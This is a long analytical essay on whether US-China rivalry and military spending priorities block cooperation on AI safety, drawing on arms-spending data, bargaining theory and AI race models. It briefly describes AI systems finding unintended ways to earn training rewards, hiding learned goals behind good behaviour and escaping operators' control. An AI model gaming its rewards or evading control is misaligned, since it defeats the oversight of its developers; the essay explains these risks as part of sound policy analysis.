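# Geopolitical rivalry as an obstacle to AI safety cooperation: testing the argument that states put conflict before welfare

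## The argument and the claims it rests on

Companies in the United States and China build most of the world's frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The two countries are also each other's chief military rivals. Some of the dangers these models pose cross borders. Criminals in one country can use a model from another to break into hospital computers in a third, and national borders would not contain a system that escaped its operators' control. Both governments therefore have a reason to work together on safety, but their rivalry discourages it.

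A common argument holds that states would rather spend on conflict than on their own citizens' welfare, so the great powers will race for military AI and will not cooperate to make AI safe. No single text sets this out in full. Its parts appear separately in UN statements about arms spending, economists' models of an AI race, and American senators' case against regulation, and people who accept one part often accept the rest.

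### Terms and parties

The technical worry behind the argument is alignment, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines as a model's propensity to use its capabilities in line with human intentions, values or norms. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) explains why developers cannot take alignment for granted. Developers train a model partly by rewarding behaviour they like, but the reward is a stand-in for what they want, and capable systems often find unintended ways to earn it. Quite different goals can also produce the same good behaviour in training, so a developer who sees only the behaviour does not know which goal the system has learned. Developers in a race have little time to check for these problems.

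AI safety cooperation means joint or coordinated work by states to prevent accidents, misuse and loss of control of AI. Its forms ask for very different amounts of trust:

- Talks, in which officials or scientists exchange views on the risks.
- Shared testing methods, so that when one country tests a model for, say, skill at designing a pathogen, the other can make sense of the result.
- Incident warnings, in which one government tells another that a model has failed, or that someone has misused it, before the harm spreads.
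- Binding limits on what each side may train or deploy. These are worth little without verification, which means checking that a party keeps its side of an agreement.

Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, use "cooperation" to mean either coordination or collaboration. In coordination, parties endorse the same goals and pursue them separately, as when ministers from 27 countries and the EU issued a joint statement at Seoul. In collaboration, parties do the work together, as when the American and British AI safety institutes ran a joint testing exercise.

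The main American actors are the White House, Congress, the Pentagon, and companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. The main Chinese actors are the Communist Party leadership, the ministries under it, the People's Liberation Army, and companies such as Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek and Huawei. A few institutes test models and study their risks, including the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in the United States and the AI Security Institute in Britain. The Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance works on similar questions in China. In the common argument, "states" covers most of these actors, even though a company can drop a safety test without the government knowing.

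Security competition is states' efforts to gain or keep military advantage over one another. In economists' textbook model of its cost, an economy that already uses all its workers and factories can produce more guns only by producing less butter. The guns-versus-butter trade-off is the claim that real governments face this choice, so that more military spending means less civilian spending, above all on welfare. Crowding out is the broader term for one use of money, people or attention reducing what remains for another. The textbook model holds total resources fixed, but a government can borrow for years, or it can raise taxes so that households pay for the guns and welfare spending is maintained. Testing whether military spending crowds out welfare therefore requires spending records.

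### The argument at full strength

Every year governments choose between spending on arms and spending on their people's health and education, and every year they find money for arms. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, comes close to this premise in the United Nations' *Rebalancing world military spending for a sustainable and peaceful future* (2025), where he complains that excessive military spending is "diverting resources from the very foundations of stability". He is criticising governments' priorities and does not say that they want war.

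AI raises the stakes of geopolitical rivalry. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) describes a "dominance doctrine", the belief that the first actor to build superintelligence, AI that surpasses the best human minds in every field, will be able to easily neutralise its opponents' defences. Believers expect AI systems to eventually take over AI research itself, after which even a small lead would keep growing. A government that believes this, or suspects that its rival does, cannot accept coming second. It then sees safety work that slows development as a military risk, and defence ministries get the money, chips, engineers and leaders' time. A pact would also require each side to hold back, trusting the promises of the government it is arming against.

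*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) turns the core of this into a formula. For two rivals A and B:

security of A = capability of A's AI − ψ × capability of B's AI

Here ψ is a positive number that measures how much the rival's capability hurts. If aligning a system slows the growth of its capability, a state that pauses for safety loses security if its rival keeps going. The paper concludes that both states will cut safety to the lowest level they can live with, which is below the level that would be best for the world. It calls this a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side gains by defecting whatever the other does, though both would be better off if both cooperated.

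Much of that conclusion follows from how security is defined in the formula, where an accident in A's own laboratory does not reduce A's security. The paper's justification is that strategic defeat is an immediate risk, while misalignment is a future one. This is a claim about how leaders weigh dangers, and it may be true of only some of them.

### Four claims that can come apart

The argument contains four claims:

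1. States put arms before welfare.
2. Rivalry makes states, and the companies they host, put AI speed before AI safety.
3. Military priorities take money, people and attention from cooperative safety work.
4. Rivals therefore cannot cooperate on AI safety.

The argument is weak where it infers from states' neglect of welfare that they won't cooperate on AI safety, because a state can fund welfare generously and still race to build AI. Marzian and Trebesch (2026) studied 114 military spending booms in 20 countries between 1870 and 2022 in *Guns and Butter* and found little evidence that governments cut social spending to pay for them. Governments tended to fund both through borrowing and taxes. A country could pay for military AI in the same way.

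A state can also put conflict before welfare and still cooperate with its rival. The Soviet Union armed for decades while its shops ran short of ordinary goods, yet it signed treaties with the United States that limited missile defences in 1972 and abolished a class of missiles in 1987. Bucknall and colleagues point to the Joint Verification Experiment, in which the two rivals worked together on methods for checking nuclear agreements.

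The argument therefore depends very little on the claim that states put conflict before welfare. Fear of a rival is enough to start an AI race, however well a state provides for its citizens. A race also doesn't make a deal impossible. In a prisoner's dilemma, both sides would gain from an agreement they could enforce, so a race that harms both sides gives them a reason to seek one. Cooperation could also fail for reasons unrelated to states' priorities, for instance because nobody knows how to inspect a data centre without exposing its secrets.

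### What would count as evidence

The claim about welfare can be tested against budgets. It would be supported if social spending fell below its expected path when military spending rose. A fall in welfare's share of the budget would not be enough, since the share can shrink while the amount spent grows. Marzian and Trebesch's result counts against the claim. *Using Military Build-Ups to Capture Fiscal Shocks* (2014) offers evidence for it in the United States, where build-ups tended to crowd out federal non-defence spending and spending by state and local governments. Both findings could be right, because non-defence spending includes roads and research as well as welfare.

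The claim about speed and safety is harder to test because it concerns causes. Good evidence would be records showing that fear of a foreign rival led to a shortened test or a dropped rule, ideally alongside a similar case where that fear was absent and the test or rule was kept. Rules that governments kept or tightened while the rivalry worsened would count against the claim. So would companies that test more carefully because customers will not buy an unreliable product. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that competition does not always reduce safety, since liability, coordination and the benefits of reliable systems can all change the outcome, and that anyone who asserts the effect has to establish it in the particular setting.

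The claim also depends on both the United States and China racing to superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues are alarmed about a race, but they judge that China does not yet appear bent on one. If they are right, the United States has more room to slow down than its politicians usually acknowledge.

If military priorities displace safety work, one would expect to find laboratories moving safety researchers onto defence contracts, safety budgets shrinking as military AI budgets grow, or diplomats too busy with export controls to prepare a meeting on testing. Growth in both military and safety work at once would count against the claim, as would military funding for reliability research that civilians could then use. Much depends on whether the two kinds of work compete for the same scarce resources. Buying tanks mostly doesn't compete with hiring safety researchers, but a defence ministry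 and a safety institute both want to hire scientists who can test whether a model can give instructions for making a nerve agent.

The word "cannot" makes the last claim the strongest of the four and the easiest to refute. One AI safety agreement that rivals kept, even though it required them to give something up, would refute it. A weaker claim, that rivals rarely cooperate or never do so on what matters most, could still be true. A long run of proposals that experts on both sides thought useful, but that failed because of the rivalry, would support the stronger claim.

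*The Closing Window* (2026) treats cooperation between rival states as possible under some conditions but not assured. The United States and China lead in AI and are also the dominant geopolitical powers, so an international regime of restraint could plausibly grow out of an agreement between them, with each bringing in its allies. The paper expects that this would become harder if AI development spread to more countries, and that a direct war between the two would rule out even basic diplomacy on the subject.

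### Wanting conflict and fearing it

The claim that states put arms before welfare has a strong version, in which states prefer conflict for its own sake, and a weak version, in which they arm because they fear their rivals. In the weak version, each side's precautions may then frighten the other, which scholars call the security dilemma. Many governments fall somewhere between the two. They want a particular island or a sphere of influence, but would be happy to get it without fighting.

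The two versions of the argument predict different responses to reassurance. A state that likes conflict will ignore or exploit a credible sign that its rival is holding back, while a frightened state will ease off if it can verify the restraint. Inspections and warning systems are therefore worth having when states act out of fear, but they would do almost nothing to restrain a state that wants conflict.

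*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) offers a small laboratory analogue of rivalry between states. Players met in pairs and chose each round between a Safe move, worth one step of progress, and an Unsafe move, worth one and a half steps and a better immediate payoff. Unsafe moves also raised a player's own chance of a setback after winning or drawing the race. The players' measured taste for risk did not predict how often they played Unsafe, but they were more likely to choose it just after their opponent had done so.

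Falling behind seemed to have an effect in the same direction, but the effect was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest versions of the analysis. The researchers found these patterns after their planned hypotheses had failed, and the players were individuals without ministries or armies. The experiment makes the weak version somewhat more plausible as a claim about psychology, but it provides limited evidence about governments.

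Disproving the strong version of the argument would not show that cooperation is feasible, because frightened states can race as hard as aggressive ones. A sincere fear of a rival's secret breakthrough may be very hard to dispel.

### Three ways to misjudge it

A large military budget does not show why a state is arming. The state may want a war, fear one, or have arms manufacturers with allies in parliament. The Kiel Institute's *Rearming for deterrence and war* (2025), a summary of Marzian and Trebesch's research, mentions Switzerland and Sweden, neutral countries that rearmed at their taxpayers' expense during the World Wars to deter attack.

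Treating a stated reason as a cause is a subtler mistake. American politicians and companies say they oppose regulation because of China. Senator Ted Cruz, announcing a hearing in 2025, said the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation", and OpenAI told the White House's science office that state-level AI laws might undermine national security. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) collects many such statements and argues that the race story persists because it suits companies that want freedom from oversight and politicians who want a simple story. If so, American rules might well have been weak even without China.

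An anonymous expert in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 specialists, sees the causation running the other way, from race dynamics to more lobbying for deregulation. Both could be true, and people can sincerely believe a reason that is also convenient for them. Knowing how firmly the same people opposed rules when no foreign rival was in view would help distinguish the two explanations. There is even less evidence about Beijing's motives. Abiri notes that internal deliberations there are opaque, so scholars have to infer intent from public messaging and successive revisions of the rules.

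Counting talks as cooperation overstates how much states cooperate. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) assessed 24 countries on their readiness for AI risks. More than half had fairly stable arrangements for taking part in international bodies and sharing standards, but fewer than 30% had them for notifying other countries of risks, sharing cases and running joint exercises. Mostly Chinese contributors produced the report, which leaves out military AI.

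Counting summits and declarations would miss that gap, and loose definitions widen it. Bucknall and colleagues, for example, use the term broadly enough that the Seoul statement already counts as cooperation. Talks do matter, since no two governments will set up a warning line without meeting first. But the measure of any meeting, including the American and Chinese summits of 2026, is whether either side afterwards ran a test, sent a warning or held back a system it would otherwise have released.

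## Testing whether states want conflict or arm out of fear

Some theorists think leaders or elites accept the cost of weapons because conflict, or preparing for it, benefits them personally. Others think leaders dislike the cost and accept it only because they fear their rivals.

### Leaders and elites who gain from conflict

The Polish economist Michał Kalecki, in *Political Aspects of Full Employment* (1943), asked why business leaders opposed government spending that would have raised their own profits. When a government borrows in a slump to spend on schools or family allowances, the people it pays buy more, so firms sell more and hire. Yet big business opposed such programmes in the 1930s, in the United States under the New Deal and in France under Léon Blum.

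Kalecki answered that business leaders were protecting their power. Politicians must avoid alarming investors while jobs depend on investors' confidence, but they have less need to if the government can create jobs itself. Business leaders also feared that public investment would spread into nationalised transport and utilities, and they objected to consumer subsidies because they believed people should earn their living. Lasting full employment would also weaken the threat of dismissal, and Kalecki thought employers valued factory discipline more than profit.

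Nazi Germany removed these objections. Big business shared control of the state, the money went on armaments, and the regime crushed the trade unions, so workers could not use the strength that secure jobs gave them. The arms programme began as a cure for unemployment but grew beyond that purpose. Other countries rearmed in response, labour ran short, and the state held down consumption to free resources for weapons. Kalecki thought such a system inevitably ended in war.

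Kalecki did not expect democracies to adopt the fascist solution. He predicted a "political business cycle", in which governments would spend during slumps and business pressure would make them cut back during booms, as he thought had happened in the United States in 1937 and 1938. The Political Quarterly's *Rediscovering Kalecki* also treats the fascist solution as unavailable to democracies. Kalecki's essay therefore gives little support to the idea that democratic elites in general prefer arms to welfare. Western European governments built welfare states after 1945 and kept unemployment low for more than two decades, which is hard to reconcile with a business veto on social spending.

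George Orwell's novel *Nineteen Eighty-Four* (1949) gives a more extreme account. According to a forbidden book that the hero reads, the purpose of war is to use up factory output without raising anyone's standard of living. If people were comfortable, they would have time to read and think, and would soon see no need for a ruling class. The rulers therefore put the surplus into projects such as the Floating Fortress, which takes as much labour as building several hundred cargo ships and is eventually scrapped. None of the three superstates can conquer another, so the war never ends, and each leadership needs its enemies to keep fighting.

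Orwell was writing fiction, and his mechanism requires rulers who understand it and stick to it for generations. But it suggests a test. If rulers arm to use up a surplus, the military's share of output should rise as a country gets richer. *Military Expenditures and Economic Growth* (Castillo, Lowell and colleagues, 2001), a RAND research institute study for the US Army, examined countries going through rapid industrialisation. France, Germany and the United States did not dramatically increase the military's share of output in the peacetime years between 1870 and 1913. Japan's share more than doubled, but Japan also fought China and Russia in that period.

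Diversionary war theory starts from a more ordinary motive, the wish to stay in office. A government that is losing support picks a quarrel abroad, hoping that citizens will rally behind it. According to Castillo and colleagues, the government first finds partners, such as armed forces that want bigger budgets and industrialists who want orders. It then tries to win over the public with nationalism and stories about the enemy. These may portray the enemy as a paper tiger that will back down under pressure, or as so inhuman that compromise is pointless. The tactic should work best in undemocratic states, where few independent bodies can contradict the government.

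Argentina's military rulers are the usual example. They invaded the Falkland Islands in April 1982 amid an economic crisis and street protests, and crowds cheered the invasion. Britain retook the islands ten weeks later, and the junta's leader lost office within days. A leader in trouble at home has safer options than starting a war, and domestic trouble can even bring rivals together. Castillo and colleagues mention the Treaty of Münchengrätz of 1833, in which Austria, Prussia and Russia promised to defend one another against liberal movements, although Austria and Russia regularly competed for influence in the Balkans.

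In *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003), Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, Alastair Smith, Randolph Siverson and James Morrow argue that a leader's choices about war depend on how many supporters the leader needs to stay in power. A dictator who depends on a few hundred generals and officials can buy their loyalty with contracts and captured land. A leader who depends on millions of voters cannot pay each of them and has to offer things that everyone shares, such as safety and schools. Defeat in war is therefore more dangerous for the elected leader, because the dictator can often keep paying his supporters after losing. The theory predicts that leaders who need few supporters will be readier to gamble on a war for spoils, while those who need many will pick wars they expect to win and put more resources into winning them.

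Democracies have almost never fought wars against one another, and they have won most of the wars they started. Both facts fit the theory, but shared values and trade might also explain the peace between democracies. The measure of how many supporters a leader needs comes largely from the ratings that political scientists use to score democracy, so it is hard to show that the number of supporters matters separately from democracy itself. Even if the theory is right, it describes leaders who tolerate the risk of war because they escape its harms, and it gives no reason to think that elected leaders arm less.

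### What drove arms spending before 1939

Castillo and colleagues also compared the motives directly in five great powers (France, Germany, Japan, Russia and the United States), dividing the years from 1870 to 1939 into three periods for each. For each of the 15 resulting episodes, they judged whether military spending reflected foreign ambitions, fear of other states or the government's need for legitimacy at home. An episode could have more than one motive. Fear appeared in 12 episodes and ambition in nine. The need for legitimacy, which is the diversionary motive, appeared only in Germany before the First World War and in Japan between the wars.

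Ambition appeared without fear in only three episodes, all between 1870 and 1890, when France, for instance, was acquiring colonies in North Africa. Even then, French leaders hardly had a taste for conflict. They wanted markets and prestige, and they put off a confrontation with Germany that they could not win.

The study is modest evidence against the idea that states prefer conflict for its own sake. Castillo and colleagues call their case studies a preliminary test, and working out what a cabinet feared in 1900 takes a lot of judgement. Their statistical results supported the fear explanation less than the case studies did. The best predictor of a country's military spending was its spending the year before, and the number of troops its rivals kept had no consistent effect. The two cases of diversion also carry extra weight because both countries went on to fight a world war.

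### Arms as a costly means

Jervis (1978) explains in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* how states that only want to keep what they have can still end up in an arms race. No world government enforces promises between them, so each provides for its own defence, and most means of defence also threaten someone else. Britain needed a large navy to protect its shipping, but the same navy could cut off Germany's trade and seize its colonies. When Germany built a fleet, the British foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, saw only the danger to Britain. He told King Edward VII that a superior German fleet would let the German army conquer Britain, while no British naval victory would bring Britain nearer to Berlin.

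Jervis analyses such situations with two games, the Stag Hunt and the prisoner's dilemma. In the Stag Hunt, a story from Rousseau, the hunters all eat best if they trap a stag together, but each will leave to chase a rabbit if he doubts that the others will stay. This is an assurance problem, in which each side prefers to cooperate if it is confident the other will. In the prisoner's dilemma, repeated play can make cooperation worthwhile, because a player who cheats may lose the benefits of future cooperation.

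Jervis holds that fear of being exploited is the main driver of the security dilemma. A state that could survive a betrayal can wait to see what its rival does, but a vulnerable one has to assume the worst. Americans argued about the hydrogen bomb in these terms. Opponents of a crash programme thought the United States was strong enough to be safe even if the Soviet Union took the lead, while supporters expected catastrophe if the Soviets got the bomb first. The dominance doctrine presents AI as the supporters saw the bomb, as a technology that would bring catastrophe if a rival got it first.

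The security dilemma is mild when defence is easier than attack, or when each side can tell the other's defensive weapons from offensive ones. It is worst when the only way to be safe is to expand. Officials can also make it worse by overlooking the possibility of cooperation. Jervis quotes a British army memorandum of 1903 on building railways towards the border of Persia and Afghanistan. It covered what would happen if Britain built, if Russia built and if both did, but left out the possibility that neither would.

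Fear and private gain can both lead a state to arm at the same time. Jervis notes that cooperation becomes especially hard when a military-industrial complex makes arms attractive in themselves, even between states that are content with what they have. Pressing needs at home make cooperation easier, because spending on weapons leaves less money for those needs.

Powell (1993), in *Guns, Butter, and Anarchy*, turns the costly-means view into a formal model. Two states repeatedly divide limited resources between things they value for their own sake and military power, which they value only for what it can secure. Each time, they also decide whether to attack. Powell shows that under certain conditions there is a peaceful equilibrium, in which neither state attacks and neither can do better by changing its strategy alone. Both states still arm, because an unarmed state would invite attack. They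 arm only enough to deter each other, since arming further would use up resources without making them safer. Two states that do not value conflict for its own sake can therefore keep large armies indefinitely.

A related model shows how much such a peace can cost. Bressler, Trager and Dafoe (2024), in *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, give each state one unit of resources per period and let the two share a set of disputed issues equally in peacetime:

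welfare per period = 1 − arms + half the value of the disputed issues

If the issues are worth 0.4 and deterrence requires 0.1 in arms, each state's welfare is 1.1. If a new weapon makes attack easier, so that deterrence requires 0.3, welfare falls to 0.9 even though no state has attacked. If attack becomes easier still, deterrence fails and the states fight.

Bressler and colleagues conclude that once war is likely anyway, a further increase in the attacker's advantage can leave states better off, because wars become shorter and the winner no longer has to arm against the loser. A state that cares only about consumption might then choose a quick war over an expensive peace, so an attack does not prove that the attacker liked conflict. The researchers warn that leaders have often expected quick victories but got years of attrition, as Japan did in China in 1937 and Germany did in the Soviet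 Union in 1941.

Deterrence may also be only part of why states arm. *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy* (Fearon 2018) presents a model in which arms also affect how two states settle their disputes, so a government may want more arms than deterrence requires. The economists Benmelech and Monteiro find that even sharp increases in military spending bring only modest gains in deterrence. Governments may be overestimating how much arms deter, or may have other reasons for buying them.

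### Why both sides can prefer a bargain to war

War destroys things the winner could otherwise have had. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, argues that this makes war puzzling even between states with bitterly opposed interests, because they could agree on the likely result and avoid the losses from fighting.

Suppose A and B both want a prize worth 1, such as a territory they could divide. A would win a war with probability 0.6, and war would cost each side 0.1. War is then worth 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 to A and 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3 to B. Any split that gives A between 0.5 and 0.7 beats war for both. More generally, A's share has to lie in the following range:

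A's chance of winning − A's cost of war < A's share < A's chance of winning + B's cost of war

The width of this bargaining range equals the two sides' combined losses from fighting, so the more destructive a war would be, the more room there is for a deal. Fearon assumes that the two sides can divide the prize, and he thinks side payments or links to other issues could make most disputes divisible in principle. He also assumes that neither side likes gambling on all or nothing and that both know there is one true probability of victory, even if their estimates of it differ.

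Fearon allows one exception, for states that enjoy fighting for its own sake. In the formula, a taste for conflict is a negative cost of war. If A gained 0.05 from fighting instead of losing 0.1, war would be worth 0.65 to A. A would then demand a larger share in any deal, but a share between 0.65 and 0.7 would still satisfy both sides. A deal becomes impossible only when A's gain from fighting is at least as large as B's loss. The same arithmetic applies to leaders who profit from a war while their citizens bear the losses. Fearon considers this cause very important in practice but leaves it out of his analysis.

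States that dislike war may still miss the bargain because each knows things about its own strength that the other does not. If A and B were both certain of winning the prize above, each would expect 0.9 from war, and no split could give both of them that much. They cannot solve this just by sharing what they know, because each has a reason to exaggerate its strength. Before the war of 1904, Russia refused to compromise with Japan because it thought Japan too weak to fight. Japan had better intelligence and knew more about its own untested army. Fearon argues that telling the Russians this would have achieved little, since they had no reason to believe it, and that explaining how Japan planned to win would have made winning harder.

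A large advantage from striking first causes a different problem. Suppose A would win with probability 0.75 if it attacked first but only 0.45 if B did. If each side still loses 0.1 by fighting, A would refrain from attacking only if it got at least 0.65 of the prize, and B only if A got at most 0.55. No split meets both conditions. Fearon doubts that this has often caused a war by itself, since the European powers of 1914 had lived in peace with the same weapons for years. He thinks it more often makes other disputes harder to settle.

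### When one side expects to fall behind

In a commitment problem, a deal fails because one side cannot credibly promise to keep it once its power has grown. Fearon uses this to explain preventive war, in which a state attacks now because it expects to be weaker later.

Suppose the prize is worth 1 in every period, and each side values a payoff one period away at 0.9 of the same payoff today. Holding the prize forever is then worth 1 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 10. War lowers each side's payoff by 1, and the winner keeps the prize for good. A's chance of winning is 0.5 now and will be 0.9 from the next period on.

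- If B fights now, it gets 0.5 × 10 − 1 = 4.
- If B waits, A can give it the whole prize for the current period, worth 1. From the next period, war is worth 0.9 × 10 − 1 = 8 to A, so A will never settle for less than 8 and B can get at most 2. Waiting is therefore worth at most 1 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8 to B.

B fights, even though an even split for ever would give each side 5, more than the 4 that each gets from war. A would gladly promise that split today, but B knows that A would have every reason to demand more in the next period. The figure of 2.8 is also a high estimate of what B gets by waiting. In Fearon's own version, A makes all the demands, so B gets nothing after the first period and waiting is worth only 1.

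The speed of the change matters as much as its size. Suppose A's chance of winning rose from 0.5 to 0.9 in ten equal steps instead of one. After the first step, B's chance of winning would still be 0.46, so war would be worth 3.6 to B, and A would have to leave B at least that much. Waiting could be worth up to 1 + 0.9 × 3.6 = 4.24 to B, more than the 4 it gets by fighting. The same holds at every later step, so B never has a reason to attack. Powell (2006) finds more generally that large, rapid shifts in power can cause bargaining to break down, and includes cases where the states are bargaining over something that is itself a source of power, such as the Golan Heights.

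A technology fits this case if governments expect it to shift the balance of power greatly in a short time. According to the dominance doctrine, AI will do this. A government that believes this, rightly or wrongly, may think the next period is only a year or two away, and will put little value on a promise to share the benefits afterwards. If AI instead spreads gradually through armies and economies, the ten-step calculation is the better guide and there is more room to bargain.

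In the example, B gets at least 1 by waiting, so it would not fight if the damage it suffered from war exceeded 4. The United States and China both have nuclear weapons, and a nuclear war would plausibly do each of them far more damage than that. Their fear of falling behind therefore seems more likely to lead to racing, sabotage or attempts to slow the other side down than to an outright attack.

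Fearon's argument differs from Jervis's in a way that matters for any remedy, because the states in the commitment problem understand each other's motives perfectly. Neither is greedy, but B fears the peace it would have to accept once A was stronger. German leaders in 1914 worried about Russia's growing power in this way. Russia might have wanted to promise restraint in the Balkans, but Fearon thinks such a deal was too obviously unenforceable to be worth proposing. The historian A. J. P. Taylor, whom Fearon quotes, went further, claiming that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 "started as a preventive war, not a war of conquest".

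Neither obstacle makes war certain. *War Is in the Error Term* argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and compares explaining a particular war to explaining why a tossed coin came up heads. The calculations show which situations are dangerous but cannot predict whether a given crisis will end in war.

### What assurance and inspection should change

Assurance and inspection should change the behaviour of a frightened state but not of one that wants conflict. A frightened state's military spending should also rise and fall with its rival's programmes, while spending in a state that wants conflict should rise with trouble at home or with the influence of people who profit from arms, whatever its rival does.

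Friendly words and exchanges of officials address doubts about motives, the problem Jervis describes, but they do little for a state that fears what its rival will be able to demand in five years. That state needs verifiable limits on the rival's future power. Fearon points out that a rising state may want to accept such limits, because they remove its rival's reason to attack. A government that ignores a rival's declarations about safe AI may therefore be acting out of fear. An offer of verifiable limits on training would be a better test of its motives.

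Offering reassurance can also endanger a state. Montgomery (2006) argues in *Breaking out of the Security Dilemma* that states can safely reveal their motives only when offensive and defensive forces differ and neither has the advantage. Montgomery's cases include Nikita Khrushchev's troop cuts and Mikhail Gorbachev's arms control. Under a 1987 treaty, Gorbachev accepted inspectors on Soviet soil and scrapped more than twice as many missiles as the United States did. These steps would set back a state that wants conflict, and they fit one that would rather spend less on arms.

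Underestimating a rival's hostility and overestimating it are both harmful. Jervis describes how British leaders treated Hitler as a man with limited grievances whom a fair settlement would satisfy, partly because of what they believed had caused the First World War. Castillo and colleagues warn of the opposite mistake, in which the United States builds up its forces to deter a rival it thinks is ambitious but is actually afraid, and so starts an arms race.

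A state's refusal to allow inspections is harder to interpret than its response to them. A government planning an attack will keep inspectors out, but a government that fears attack may do the same if inspectors would also see secrets it relies on for its security.

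## Checking whether governments cut welfare to pay for arms

Governments spent $2,887 billion on their armed forces in 2025, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2026). The total rose for the eleventh year in a row and came to 2.5% of world GDP, the highest share since 2009.

A total like this can't show what governments gave up to pay for arms, though people often cite such totals as proof that states put arms before welfare. Economies and public budgets grow as well. Military spending reached a record total in 2025, but its average share of government spending fell from 7.0% in 2024 to 6.9%.

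Military spending by the two leading AI powers over the past decade fits the claim poorly. China's rose by 62% in real terms between 2016 and 2025, but SIPRI estimates that it was 1.7% of GDP in both years, because the economy grew about as fast. American military spending rose by 11%, while its share of GDP fell from 3.4% to 3.1%. Part of that fall occurred because the Pentagon received no new money for military aid to Ukraine in 2025.

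Military budgets also include some spending that resembles welfare. SIPRI counts soldiers' pensions and social services, and governments have reasons to classify other spending as military too. NATO's members agreed in 2025 to spend 5% of GDP by 2035, of which 1.5 points can go to loosely defined security-related projects. Italy reportedly tried to count the cost of a bridge to Sicily toward the target.

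### Three ways to pay

A government that wants more arms has to find the money somewhere:

extra arms spending = extra borrowing + extra tax revenue + cuts in other spending

The extent to which governments cut welfare to pay for arms varies widely. Germany has exempted military spending above 1% of GDP from its legal borrowing limit, which lets it borrow more for defence. Britain has cut foreign aid, so much of the loss falls on people abroad. In Russia, the military accounted for 20% of government spending in 2025. The civilian part of the country's social policy budget has shrunk steadily since 2022, while the part linked to the military has grown every year. Ukraine spends 40% of its GDP on its armed forces, and its partners sent $52.2 billion in 2025 to support its budget.

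Anyone can defend either side of the argument by choosing among such cases. Studies that cover many countries are harder to bend.

### Results from many countries

Using detailed central government accounts, Marzian and Trebesch found little evidence of social cuts in 114 military booms. Governments paid for wartime booms mainly with debt and for peacetime booms with a more even mix of debt and taxes. The debt later fell, but taxes were still higher 15 years or more after the boom. The United States was unusual in paying for the Korean War mostly with taxes. According to Marzian and Trebesch's policy brief *How to Finance Europe's Military Buildup* (2025), the average American tax rate on capital rose by more than ten percentage points, to 62%.

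The same brief describes a case that researchers looking only for cuts could miss. In the mid-1930s Britain refused to run deficits, and it made room in the budget for arms by halting the growth of spending on education and social affairs. Benefits didn't have to fall, but people got less than they would have if spending had kept growing. Marzian and Trebesch similarly recommend that Europe today temporarily freeze the growth of social transfers to help manage the debt from rearmament. A finding of "little evidence of cuts" therefore doesn't rule out slower growth in welfare spending.

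*How governments finance and defund military spending* (Bolouri, Lohse and Qari, 2026) covers 167 countries, mostly since the Second World War. When military spending rose by one percentage point of GDP, deficits covered 62% of the cost on average, higher taxes 20% and cuts in civilian spending 18%. These figures don't show how much of the 18% came from welfare.

Arming and disarming also had unequal effects. A fall of ten percentage points in the military's share of GDP raised the civilian share by five points, but a rise of ten points lowered it by less than two. If both figures held for the same country, a ten-point build-up followed by an equal run-down would leave the civilian share more than three points higher than at the start. This is consistent with Marzian and Trebesch's finding on taxes, since a government that keeps its wartime taxes has money to spend when the threat fades.

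A staff chapter in the International Monetary Fund's *World Economic Outlook* (2026) examines 215 military booms across 164 countries since 1946. It reports no clear evidence that the booms as a whole crowded out welfare spending, but it does report large cuts in two kinds of case.

In 26% of booms, governments paid mainly by cutting other spending. In these cases, spending other than defence and debt interest fell by more than 20% in real terms within three years, or about 2% of GDP. Some fall was expected, because the staff picked these booms for their cuts to other spending. But they also found that about half of the fall was in social spending, spread across social protection, health and education. In advanced economies, social spending fell less, by about 7% in real terms.

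Social spending also fell in wartime, by which the IMF means fighting on a country's own soil. A decision to put arms before welfare may explain only part of this fall. *Wars Impose Lasting Economic Costs, While More Defense Spending Means Hard Choices* (Balima, Lagerborg and Weaver, 2026) describes how output and tax collection collapse in countries where major conflicts take place. Such a government would probably have to cut welfare even if it bought no extra weapons. In peacetime defense spending booms, social spending did not fall on average.

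Poor countries ought to be the likeliest place to find a trade-off, because they have less room to borrow. David, Miningou and colleagues (2026), in *Military Spending and Crowding-Out Effects*, studied 33 countries in sub-Saharan Africa from 1990 to 2023 and tried three methods:

- They followed what happened after unusually large increases in the military's share of the budget. Health's share fell by up to 0.3 percentage points for a few years, and education's share showed no clear change.
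- They predicted each country's military spending from its economy, debt, aid and conflict deaths, then treated any departure from the prediction as a surprise. Surprises had little effect on health or education.
- They used changes in military spending that they could trace to outside influences, such as weapons imports and the price of American ammunition. A typical-sized rise in the military's share then cut education's share by 1.1 points and health's by nearly 1.3 points after five years.

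The researchers prefer the last method because it guards against being misled by events that affect both military spending and welfare. An insurgency, for example, can raise military spending and disrupt schools at the same time, which makes it hard to tell whether one budget took money from the other. But the result is fragile, since it disappeared when they left out any one of their three outside influences. Even with this method, health spending per person and education spending per child did not fall significantly.

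Military spending seemed to crowd out health spending when a country had little access to aid, but not when aid was fairly plentiful. Britain's decision to pay for arms out of its aid budget could therefore reduce health spending in Africa, although nobody in these studies has traced the money that far.

### Why the findings conflict

Much of the disagreement comes from how studies measure spending. Suppose a government spends 100, including 10 on arms and 10 on health, and then borrows another 10 for arms. Health still gets 10, but its share of the budget has dropped from 10% to about 9%. A study of budget shares will report that arms crowded out health, while a study of money spent will not. David and colleagues found both patterns in the same countries.

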